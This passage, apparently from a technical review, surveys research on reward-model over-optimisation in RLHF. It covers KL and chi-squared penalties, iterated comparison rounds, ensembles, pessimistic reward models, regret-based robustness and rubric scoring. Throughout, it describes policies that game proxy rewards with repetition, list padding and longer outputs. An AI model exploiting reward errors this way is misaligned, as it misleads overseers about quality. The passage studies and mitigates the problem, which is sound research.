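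In the noisy condition, Aouad and colleagues sampled labels from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of them. The fits became somewhat worse, ranging from 94.7% to 96.3% across proxy sizes and optimisation methods. Gold rewards for individual prompts were also not exactly normal. In all four prompts they examined, the tail of low rewards was longer than the tail of high rewards. The law therefore fits reasonably well even when its assumptions are only roughly true.

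The evidence supports the shape of the law better than the explanation for it. In the theory, a response that wins its only comparison is on average $0.56\sigma$ better than the mean, and comparing other pairs reveals nothing more about it. With separate pairs, the theoretical gain therefore cannot exceed $0.56\sigma$, however large $M$ is. The test responses also never appeared in the training data, so the measured growth must come from the reward model's ability to generalise, which the theory represents only through $p$.

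The numbers of prompts and training updates also increased with the number of comparisons. The smallest data set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000, so the variety of prompts may matter more than the number of comparisons. Each update used 600 comparisons, so the proxy received one update with the smallest data set and 500 with the largest. In Gao and colleagues' earlier check, extra passes over the same comparisons hardly helped, but that check used different models.

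The experiment does not test the recommended KL budget, because the team fitted the peak gold reward against $M$ but not the KL distance at which the peak occurred. If gold reward was still rising at $n = 8{,}192$, the recorded peak only marks where the search ended. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy or have people judge the answers, and they list both as future work. Their tilting results come from reweighting the same 8,192 responses.

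### The KL penalty as early stopping

The KL penalty is the most common way to limit a policy's movement. Gao and colleagues tested whether it also increases the gold reward achieved at a given KL distance. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size with several penalty weights and plotted gold reward against KL distance. The runs followed the same curve, but a heavier penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance. In this experiment, the penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping an unpenalised run early.

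The penalty increased the proxy reward at a given KL distance, so it widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. A developer who could see only the proxy reward would have wrongly concluded that the penalised policy was better. For this reason, Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in the rest of their reinforcement-learning experiments.

If the result holds, looking for the peak takes less compute with early stopping than with a penalty. A single run without a penalty passes through every distance, and a developer can save copies of the policy along the way. Each penalty weight needs its own run and tests only the distances up to where that run settles. A penalty is still useful for keeping an unattended run from drifting indefinitely.

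Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also noticed that PPO's clipping seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, but couldn't explain why.

A later experiment confirms that including a penalty does not by itself prevent collapse. Wolf and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.0001 in the runs that collapsed beyond 200 nats. At 200 nats, this penalty subtracts only 0.02 from the average reward. Theoretical work suggests that the form of the penalty matters as well as its weight.

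### Why KL distance misses some risks

KL distance is a poor guide to how wrong a reward model may be about a new policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show that another measure is better suited to this. Let $e(y)$ be the reward model's error on a response, ignoring the arbitrary constant for each prompt, and let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error over the reference policy's responses. To find the average error under an optimised policy, we can reweight the reference policy's responses and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

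$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|e|\right] \le \varepsilon\sqrt{C}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right].$$

The quantity $C$ is the average ratio of the two policies' probabilities, while KL distance is the average *logarithm* of that ratio. Subtracting 1 from $C$ gives the chi-squared divergence, up to a constant factor that depends on the definition.

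KL divergence can stay small even when a rare response becomes much more likely, because it uses the logarithm of the probability ratio. Raising a one-in-a-million response to 1%, as in the earlier example of a rare response with an enormous score, moves the policy only 0.08 nats but increases $C$ from 1 to about 101. The reward model's average error can then be ten times as large as under the reference policy.

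For best-of-n, the density $nu^{n-1}$ from the derivation of its KL distance gives $C = n^2/(2n-1)$, or about $n/2$:

| n | KL distance (nats) | $C$ | Largest possible growth in average error, $\sqrt{C}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 2.3 | 1.5 times |
| 64 | 3.17 | 32 | 5.7 times |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 30,000 | 173 times |

These are worst cases, but *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that losses can grow at this rate. Its proof uses a response that the reference policy gives with probability at least $3/n$, so best-of-n has at least a 95% chance of drawing it. In this construction, best-of-n falls short of a better policy by at least $0.17\,\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$.

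The square root arises because the rarer a response is, the more the reward model can overrate it without a noticeable effect on the model's average error. If the model's only mistake is to overrate one response of probability $3/n$ by $\Delta$, its mean squared error is $\varepsilon^2 = 3\Delta^2/n$, so $\Delta = \varepsilon\sqrt{n/3}$. A larger $n$ makes best-of-n more likely to find such rare responses. For normally distributed rewards, the gain from selection grows only as $\sqrt{\log n}$, so the potential loss, which grows as $\sqrt{n}$, eventually exceeds it.

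### A chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues propose penalising the chi-squared divergence as well as the KL divergence. With penalty weight $\beta$, the best policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{r(y) - Z}{\beta},$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A KL penalty alone gives the same equation without the first term.

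The extra term limits how much more likely any response can become. Each policy's probabilities add up to 1, so at least one response has a ratio of 1 or less, and the left side is at most 1 for that response. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the left side can differ by at most $R/\beta$ between two responses, so no ratio can exceed $1 + R/\beta$. With a KL penalty alone, the same argument gives a limit of $e^{R/\beta}$. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the limit is 21 with the extra term and 485 million without it.

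The method doesn't need a separate reward model. Huang and colleagues replace the log-ratio in the DPO loss with the new left side and clip extreme values. They call the result χPO. They keep the KL term because a pure chi-squared penalty can reduce a response's probability to exactly zero, where the substitution behind DPO no longer works.

One of their examples shows the benefit. A policy has four possible responses. The safe one has a true reward of 0.5, and the reference policy gives it half the time. An excellent response has a reward of 1 and a terrible one has a reward of 0, and each has a probability of 0.5%. A fourth response, also with a reward of 0, makes up the remaining 49%. Among data sets of 100 pairs, about 13% would contain neither of the two rare responses. The reward model would then have no evidence about which is which, and it might swap their scores. Solving the equations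 for that case gives:

| Penalty weight | Terrible response, KL penalty | True reward | Terrible response, mixed penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.42 | 1.7% | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.20 | 2.9% | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 0.00 | 5.1% | 0.47 |

The reference policy's average true reward is 0.255, and training with either of the two smaller KL penalties leaves the policy below that. At a weight of 0.2, the KL penalty does slightly better than the mixed penalty, which restricts the policy too much. With the best weight for each, the KL penalty reaches about 0.42 and the mixed penalty about 0.48, which is close to the 0.5 from always giving the safe response.

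Huang and colleagues prove that χPO can compete with any policy whose responses the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. The amount of data DPO needs can depend on the worst-covered policy it might return. The χPO guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can offer an equivalent guarantee for preferences that no set of scores can explain, such as cyclic ones. The bound also contains the factor $e^{2R}$, which is about 22,000 for rewards that span 5 units, so developers can't use it to work out how many comparisons to collect.

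The experiments are preliminary. Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries, with three random seeds per setting, and GPT-4o judged the results against a baseline:

| Penalty weight | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
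| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, a weight of 0.05 and one pass, the two methods did equally well within the margin of error. χPO did better when training went on too long or the penalty was too small, so it protects against a badly chosen setting more than it raises the best attainable quality. It still over-optimised at the larger weight, where its win rate fell by 8.5 points between one and four passes.

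At the same weight, χPO stayed much closer to the reference policy, so the table doesn't show which method gives better summaries at the same distance from it. A developer still has to choose the weight. In the theory, the best weight depends on the true quality of the candidate policies, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find that weight from the data.

### The predicted benefit of fresh comparisons

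Developers can safely optimise a policy further if people keep comparing its latest responses. In each round, the developer collects comparisons of the current policy's responses, retrains the reward model with them and optimises the policy again. Retraining fits the reward model to the kind of text the policy has started to produce.

Gao and colleagues derived the possible benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning, $R = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL distance. Here $\beta$ is again the fitted constant that controls the decline and not a penalty weight. Suppose that training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds. Each round covers $d/k$ and gains $\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$. Adding up the $k$ rounds gives

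$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

The benefit over a single round is $\beta d\log k$. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $d = 3$, one round gives a gold reward of $3(1 - 0.5\ln 3) = 1.35$. Three rounds of distance 1 give 3.0, because $\log 1 = 0$, so each round gains $\alpha$.

The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, so each new reward model is as reliable around the latest policy as the first one was around the reference policy, and improvements are as easy to find. It also assumes that distances add up in $d$ and not in KL, so three rounds of 1 nat each would leave the policy 9 nats from its starting point. Gao and colleagues based this second assumption on their observation that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

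The formula must fail when the rounds become very short. For normally distributed gold rewards with a standard deviation of 1, no policy at $d = 3$ can gain more than $3\sqrt{2} = 4.24$. The formula gives 4.04 for six rounds but 4.27 for seven, which is above this maximum. Gao and colleagues expected such a limit and called for experiments to test how well the assumptions hold.

### Four rounds in practice

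Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with their small Pythia models. In each round, they added gold-model labels for 1,000 pairs of the latest policy's responses, retrained the reward model from its original starting weights, and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. Gold reward improved with successive rounds for most methods, and the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed. For most methods, the improvement became small after the third round, and every method still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth.

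The choice of starting policy had a large effect. Restarting from the reference policy each round was the most reliable option. Continuing from the latest policy, which is closest to what Gao and colleagues assumed, gave the worst results. The policy over-optimised in the first two rounds and never recovered, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, which left PPO little variety in the policy's responses to select from.

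A compromise was to start each round from an average of the weights before and after the previous round. Results improved steadily, but the most severely collapsed runs didn't recover, and the method didn't match full restarts.

These results show that fresh comparisons don't automatically repair a damaged policy. They test the formula less well, partly because Wolf and colleagues didn't fit it. The predicted benefit comes from dividing a fixed distance into short rounds, each ending before much damage occurs. Wolf and colleagues ran every round for the full 6,000 steps, well past the peak in the first round. They conclude that early stopping is important when training will continue from the resulting policy. The formula also doesn't describe the restarts, because the distance returns to zero each time, so the improvement there must come from a better reward model, which changes $\alpha$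 or $\beta$.

Both the freshness and the number of comparisons seem to matter. When Wolf and colleagues trained the reward model on only the latest 1,000 instructions, the fourth round was much better than the first, although the amount of data was the same. Pooling the data from all rounds did better still, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. A sample of constant size drawn from all rounds was only slightly better than the latest data, so the advantage of pooling seems to come mostly from having up to four times as many comparisons.

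Average rewards can miss remaining problems, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards, after putting both on the same scale. In every round, the distributions first became more similar as the policy moved away from the reference, then grew apart again at large KL distances. They describe an ideal end point where retraining the reward model on the optimised policy's responses would not change it. Repeated rounds are not guaranteed to reach this point, because a small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the policy.

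### Stopping with independent judgements

These results make checking the policy's responses more efficient, but none of them gives a stopping distance that a developer could use without that checking. The steps below combine these results with the earlier findings on human judgements. The experiments support the individual steps, but not the procedure as a whole.

1. **Set aside prompts and judges before training.** The prompts should play no part in training the reward model or the policy. The judges should have more time or expertise than the original labellers, so that they can catch persuasive mistakes. A second reward model with different training data and a different base model can do a first screening at low cost, but it can't replace the judges.

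2. **Save copies of the policy at even steps in $d$.** For reinforcement learning, one run with little or no KL penalty covers the whole range. For best-of-n, one large pool of responses per prompt provides results for every smaller $n$. Past experience with a similar reward model can suggest where to look, after adding about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in comparisons.

3. **Check whether the proxy still agrees with the judges.** Under exact tilting, quality peaks when its correlation with the proxy reward falls to zero. Judges can test for this by comparing two responses to the same prompt from one saved policy. If they choose the one with the higher proxy reward 62% of the time, as Stiennon and colleagues' labellers did after PPO, about 70 pairs are enough to put the result two standard errors above chance. A fall to 50% is a warning sign, but it doesn't mark the peak exactly, because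 a count of pairs ignores how much better one response is. In Gans's example with three responses, only about 20% of pairs agree at the peak.

4. **Compare neighbouring policies directly.** In the earlier example of two policies with win rates of 61% and 58% against a common baseline, detecting the difference took about 2,100 judgements for each policy. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the better policy would win about 53% of direct comparisons, which takes only about 1,000 judgements in total to detect.

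5. **Prefer the earlier policy when the results are close.** According to Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, stopping at half the best $d$ keeps 85% of the maximum gain, while going to twice the best $d$ keeps 61%.

6. **Repeat the final comparison on new prompts.** The highest of several noisy results is usually too high. If ten policies were equally good and each measured win rate had an independent standard error of 2 points, the apparent winner would look about 3 points better than it was.

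7. **Collect more comparisons if the best policy isn't good enough.** People should compare the chosen policy's responses, and the developer should add these comparisons to the old ones, retrain the reward model and restart from the reference policy. The final test prompts need replacing in each round, because a developer who keeps choosing policies by the same judgements will eventually over-optimise those as well.

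## Making the reward score harder to exploit

Stopping at the right distance leaves the reward model's errors in place. Developers can also change the score so that optimising it harder does less damage. Most remedies either combine several reward models or lower the scores of responses that the preference comparisons provide little evidence about. A more recent approach focuses on ranking the best responses correctly.

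### Rules for combining reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same task. If they make different mistakes, a response that one model overrates will usually get an ordinary score from the others. Let $r_1, \dots, r_k$ be the scores that $k$ models give one response, and let $\bar r$ be their mean. Researchers usually optimise one of these quantities:

$$\bar r, \qquad \min_i r_i, \qquad \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2.$$

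These are the mean, the worst case and the mean with a penalty on the variance. Suppose that five models score a good answer, A, and a poor answer, B, which the fifth model badly overrates:

| | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.61 |

On its own, the fifth model scores B 4.2 points higher than A. Averaging cuts that lead to 0.2 but still selects B, while the other two rules select A.

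The worst-case rule prevents a single overrating model from raising a response's score, but it also lets a single underrating model lower a good response's score, however highly the others rate it. The variance penalty instead limits how much an overrating model can raise the score. If four models give a response 0 and the fifth gives it $x$, the penalised score at $\lambda = 0.5$ is $0.2x - 0.08x^2$, which is at most 0.125 for any $x$.

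Both cautious rules compare scores across models, but each model can add its own arbitrary constant to its scores for each prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this makes a minimum or a median across models meaningless. If we subtract 3 from both of the fifth model's scores in the example, A's lowest score becomes −2.2 while B's is still 0.1, so the worst-case rule selects B. The variance-penalised rule also switches to B, which now scores 0.35 against A's −0.45. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

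### Ensembles judged by a gold model

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with open models. The gold model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model fitted to human preferences, supplied the labels and scored the results. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and most of the proxy reward models had 44 million. The team reversed 25% of the labels in one version of the data to imitate human disagreement. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same 46,000 prompts, differing only in the order of the data and the random starting weights of the scalar head.

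The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 samples per prompt, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. Ensembles reached a final gold reward up to 30% higher than the average for single reward models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. Gold reward never declined within this range under the worst-case and variance-penalised rules, but it did under the mean rule when the labels were noisy.

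These percentages overstate the advantage for a developer who stops optimising at the right time, because they compare gold rewards at the end of optimisation, when gold reward had already passed its peak for some of the single reward models. In the noisy condition, the ensembles' final responses had higher gold rewards than the single models' on only about 58% of prompts. That figure was almost the same for all three rules, so most of the final benefit came from averaging rather than caution.

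Choosing a cautious rule mattered more under PPO. With 7-million-parameter proxies and noisy labels, the final policy beat those trained on single reward models 51% of the time under the mean rule, 58% under the worst-case rule and 59% under the variance-penalised rule. The variance penalty also kept the policy away from responses on which the reward models disagreed. In the main noisy-label experiment, the variance between models rose during training to about 1.2 times its starting value with the penalty, compared with about 2.5 times under the mean rule.

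Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation under PPO but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of gold reward, even when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation, and the policy then improved much less.

The distances in these PPO runs are not comparable with those in most other studies, because Coste and colleagues estimated KL as half the average squared log-ratio, which is accurate only for small changes. If they applied this estimate to whole responses, a reported distance of 150 would correspond to a true KL divergence of at most about 17 nats, because the square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares.

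The published samples illustrate what the gold model could and couldn't measure. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model repeated that the airport was "a major hub" until it reached the length limit. The policy trained with the variance penalty gave a more varied answer, but wrongly placed the airport 70 miles east of the city.

The ensemble requires training five small reward models and running all of them on every response. Four models did nearly as well as five, and noticeably better than three. Fine-tuning several copies of a small model takes much less compute than pretraining a larger one, and the ensembles still helped when the proxy reward models were nearly as large as the policy.

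### Different pretraining and shared mistakes

The models in those ensembles all started from the same pretrained network. To test whether this matters, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of Google's T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The versions differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text they learned from. They then fine-tuned each version five times for each task, mostly on human comparisons, which produced 25 reward models per task and size.

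The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data but often chose different responses. When two of the largest models each chose from 16 candidate summaries, they picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared the same pretraining and 40% of the time if they didn't.

A second reward model also misses more of the first one's errors when the two share pretraining. When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick an average of 0.53 points higher than models with different pretraining did, but only 0.25 points higher than models with the same pretraining did. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the earlier Anthropic test may have understated the problem, because its two reward models shared a pretrained base.

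Ensembles whose members had different pretraining also selected better responses. The table gives win rates against the starting policy for the 3-billion-parameter models. The judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same human comparisons.

| Reward used for selection | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean of five, same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
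| Mean of five, different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Worst case of five, different pretraining | 88.3% | 79.2% |

In this experiment, the mean usually matched or beat the more cautious rules, although in the previous one it was the only rule that over-optimised under best-of-n. The difference may come from the much smaller number of samples here, which gave extreme errors fewer chances to appear.

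PPO moved the policy much further than best-of-n, and over-optimisation returned. The clearest case is dialogue with the smallest reward models. Each entry is the larger reward model's average score after training with a given KL penalty:

| KL penalty weight | Single reward model | Mean, same pretraining | Mean, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **1.43** | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | **1.50** | **1.75** |
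| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Different pretraining raised the peak, moved it to a lighter penalty and slowed the decline, but didn't prevent it. For the larger reward models, the judge's scores often showed no decline in the range tested. Those scores may understate over-optimisation, though, because the judge was trained on the same comparisons as the models it was judging. Win rates from PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been exposed to the comparisons, showed more over-optimisation. Neither ensemble study included human evaluation of its results.

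Some errors remained because every reward model in the ensemble made them. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a dialogue policy on an ensemble of reward models with different pretraining, the share of answers written as lists rose to roughly half, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. A separate ensemble that rewarded factual consistency led to shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which reduced the policy's opportunities to make factual errors.

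A short calculation shows why adding models can't solve this. Suppose that each model's error has variance 1 and the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error is then

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}.$$

With $\rho = 0.6$, five models reduce the variance from 1 to 0.68, and even infinitely many would reduce it only to 0.6. The cautious rules don't help either, because they respond to disagreement and a shared error causes none. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that shared errors arise when a policy moves so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

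Pretraining several models from scratch is too expensive for most developers, although the team released its checkpoints. Weight averaging, which Ramé and colleagues applied to reward models in 2024, is much cheaper to run. Developers fine-tune several copies of one pretrained model and average their parameters to form a single network. If the copies differed only in the final layer, with weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$, the merged score would equal the ensemble's mean exactly:

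$$\Bigl(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i w_i\Bigr)^{\!\top} h = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i w_i^\top h.$$

When reward models differ in every layer, averaging their weights gives only approximately the same score as averaging their outputs. Scoring with the merged model takes only as much computation as scoring with one model, but it produces a single score, so there is no disagreement between models to penalise. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, studies of weight averaging had used only reward models with the same pretraining, so merging had not benefited from more varied models.

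### Why a cautious estimate can beat the best fit

Developers can estimate the uncertainty of a reward score from disagreement among the models in an ensemble, or from the amount of data behind the score. Using the amount of data helps because maximum likelihood treats a score based on two comparisons the same as one based on a thousand.

Suppose people have compared response A with a baseline 1,000 times and preferred A 700 times. They have also compared each of ten poor responses with the baseline twice, and each poor response has a 30% chance of winning any one comparison. The chance that at least one of them wins both its comparisons is $1 - 0.91^{10}$, or 61%. A Bradley–Terry fit with a separate score for each response would give any such response an unlimited score, and a policy optimised against the fit would choose it over A.

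A pessimistic method ranks responses by the lowest win rate that is plausible given the data. At 95% confidence, this lower bound is about 68% for response A and 22% for a response that won its only two comparisons, so the method chooses A.

The general argument takes one line. Let $V(y)$ be a response's true value, let $L(y)$ be a lower bound on it, and let $\hat y$ be the response with the highest lower bound. For any other response $y^*$,

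$$V(\hat y) \ge L(\hat y) \ge L(y^*) = V(y^*) - \bigl[V(y^*) - L(y^*)\bigr].$$

The shortfall compared with $y^*$ is at most the uncertainty about $y^*$. Uncertainty about other responses doesn't affect this bound, so the data need to cover only one good response well. The guarantee for χPO in the previous section has the same form.

We can't keep a separate lower bound for every response a language model might give. Eisenstein and colleagues cite Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) as an example of methods that calculate a set of plausible reward functions and optimise the policy against the worst of them. They object that such a set accounts for having too few comparisons but not for flaws in the features that the reward model inherited from pretraining. If those features don't distinguish a helpful list from a padded one, a bound calculated from them may be wrong even when the estimated uncertainty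 is small.

### Training a pessimistic reward model

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train the caution into a single reward model. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), starts from an ordinary reward model $r$ and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}n}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r] + \beta\,\mathcal{L}(r).$$

At each step, best-of-n selects the responses that the current reward model scores highest. Training then lowers their scores relative to those of the reference policy's responses. The last term is the Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons, which penalises any reduction that contradicts the human choices. Here, $\beta$ is the weight on the comparison data, not a KL penalty.

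We apply the formula to the example above, with the baseline as the reference response and $\beta = 0.01$. We assume that one poor response won both of its comparisons by chance and that best-of-n always finds the highest-scoring response. At the minimum, A's predicted win rate falls only from 70% to 60%, because 1,000 comparisons support it. In this simple case, PET removes the poor response's unlimited score and false advantage over A, but leaves the two tied.

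PET raised best-of-n's win rate against human-written summaries of Reddit posts from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues also ran PPO on the pessimistic reward without a KL penalty. The policy moved far from the reference and performed about as well as policies trained with DPO and χPO, or better. It scored significantly higher than the baselines on a set of film reviews for which the true reward was available.

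These results suggest that a large KL distance need not be harmful if the reward model has learned to give unfamiliar text lower scores. They are weaker evidence about the peak in quality, because comparing final policies can't show whether quality had already begun to fall. PET adds a fine-tuning stage that requires generating and scoring $n$ responses for each prompt, but the finished reward model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

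### When worst-case scoring is too cautious

Caution can also suppress real improvements. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that worst-case methods optimise the wrong quantity: a policy's worst-case *value*, which is its lowest average reward under any plausible reward function. They propose minimising the policy's worst-case *regret* instead, which is the most it could fall short of the best policy for the same reward function.

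Suppose that the true rewards for one prompt may differ from the proxy rewards $r_i$ by a total of at most $\delta$ points, and that the policy gives response $i$ with probability $\pi_i$. The worst case for value takes all $\delta$ points from the response that the policy gives most often. The worst case for regret adds them to a high-scoring response that the policy gives too rarely. The two methods therefore maximise

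$$\sum_i \pi_i r_i - \delta \max_i \pi_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_i \pi_i r_i - \max_i\,(r_i - \delta\pi_i).$$

With proxy rewards of 3, 2 and 0 and $\delta = 6$, the best policies are:

| Method | Reward 3 | Reward 2 | Reward 0 | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case value | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 |
| Worst-case regret | 56% | 39% | 6% | 2.44 |

The value method ignores the reward model, while the regret method spreads probability across responses but gives more to those with higher scores. Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks every response correctly, the regret policy's true reward is at least as high as the value policy's. But with a correct ranking, always giving the top response would do at least as well as either. The theorem shows that the worst-case value method is more cautious than necessary when the ranking is right, but it doesn't establish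 which method is better when the ranking is wrong.

In training, the method adds a bonus to the proxy reward, which is largest for high-scoring responses that the policy seldom gives. The experiments used GRPO with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy and no KL penalty. A larger reward model, which agreed with the proxy on 85.7% of pairs, supplied the gold reward. The table gives the gain over the starting policy at each method's peak, averaged over five runs:

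| Method | Peak gain in gold reward | KL at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 33 |
| Ensemble, variance-penalised | 1.00 | 36 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 33 |
| Worst-case regret, simple version | 1.17 | 29 |
| Worst-case regret, full version | **1.43** | 32 |

The full version of the regret method raised GRPO's peak gold reward by 13% and reached that peak at a shorter distance, so it gained more gold reward per nat. The simple version, which gives the whole bonus to one sampled response, did worse than ordinary GRPO. The method adds little computation, but Wang and colleagues chose its settings using a stronger reward model, so a developer without one could not tune it in the same way.

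Both ensembles reached lower peaks than plain PPO, which seems to contradict the earlier results. But Coste and colleagues mostly compared policies at the end of training, so their results included the benefit of preventing a decline, which a comparison of peaks leaves out. The models, data and training algorithm also differed, so the table doesn't show that ensembles generally lower the peak. It does suggest that a developer who can reliably find the peak may gain less from an ensemble than one who can't.

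### Errors among the best responses

The same number of ranking mistakes can be harmless or disastrous, depending on where they occur. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analyse a simple case. Under the reference policy, true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a response's quality is also its chance of beating another response from that policy. The proxy gives out the same set of scores but may assign them to the wrong responses. If $q(u)$ is the true quality of responses with proxy score $u$, exponential tilting with penalty weight $\beta$ gives a win rate of

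$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}.$$

The KL distance depends only on $\beta$, so we can compare different errors at the same distance by holding $\beta$ fixed. The exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response with the top proxy score gets 148 times the weight of one with a middle score.

Consider one proxy that reverses the order of the worse half of responses and another that reverses the better half. Each ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, so a test of overall accuracy couldn't tell them apart. The formula gives very different win rates:

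| KL distance (nats) | Correct proxy | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 79% | 77% | 63% |
| 1.30 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 2.00 | 95% | 95% | 55% |

If the errors are among the better responses, the win rate peaks near 0.57 nats and then falls back towards 50%, whereas errors among the worse responses soon stop mattering. The analysis assumes that equally good responses always get the same score, so it leaves out features such as length that raise the score at every level of quality.

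Making a reward model more accurate on excellent responses is difficult because the starting policy rarely produces them. A developer can get them from a stronger model, but the reward model may then learn to recognise the stronger model's style. Zhang and colleagues tested this on medical questions by training Bradley–Terry reward models on 5,000 pairs. When the pairs came from the starting policy, the resulting policy had a win rate of 26.8% against Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family. The win rate was 22.4% with pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30.7% with both sets, but using both did not improve the score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

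### Scoring with rubrics

Zhang and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry reward model with a rubric for each prompt, a list of yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 3. GPT-4.1 writes the rubric, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checks each response against it. The reward is the weighted share of criteria the response meets. Because the criteria concern content, the stronger model's style should have less influence on the score.

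A first-draft rubric often fails to separate two very good answers. To refine it, the method scores a pool of responses from strong models and has GPT-4.1 revise the rubric to distinguish the top two. It then repeats the process with the revised rubric. In one example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric added criteria such as recommending an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

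The team used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B-Base, the version of Qwen3-8B without the later training that makes it a chatbot, and GPT-4.1 compared the results with Qwen3-8B's answers:

| Rubric | General requests | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair from a weaker model | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one pair from a strong model | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
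| Refined with four pairs from a strong model | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined with four pairs from varied strong models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The first-draft rubrics did worse in medicine than the Bradley–Terry model trained on the starting policy's responses, so the advantage came from refining the rubrics and not from the format alone. In longer runs, policies trained with first-draft rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained with rubrics refined repeatedly on varied responses peaked later and higher, and declined only late in training.

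The accuracy figures only partly support the explanation. On pairs of good responses, the rubrics' agreement with GPT-4.1 rose from 40.3% for the first drafts to 49.2% after four refinements with one strong model, counting ties as errors. Rubrics refined with varied strong models agreed slightly less often, at 47.9%, but produced better policies. The more varied examples must have helped in a way that agreement doesn't measure, such as by covering more kinds of mistakes.

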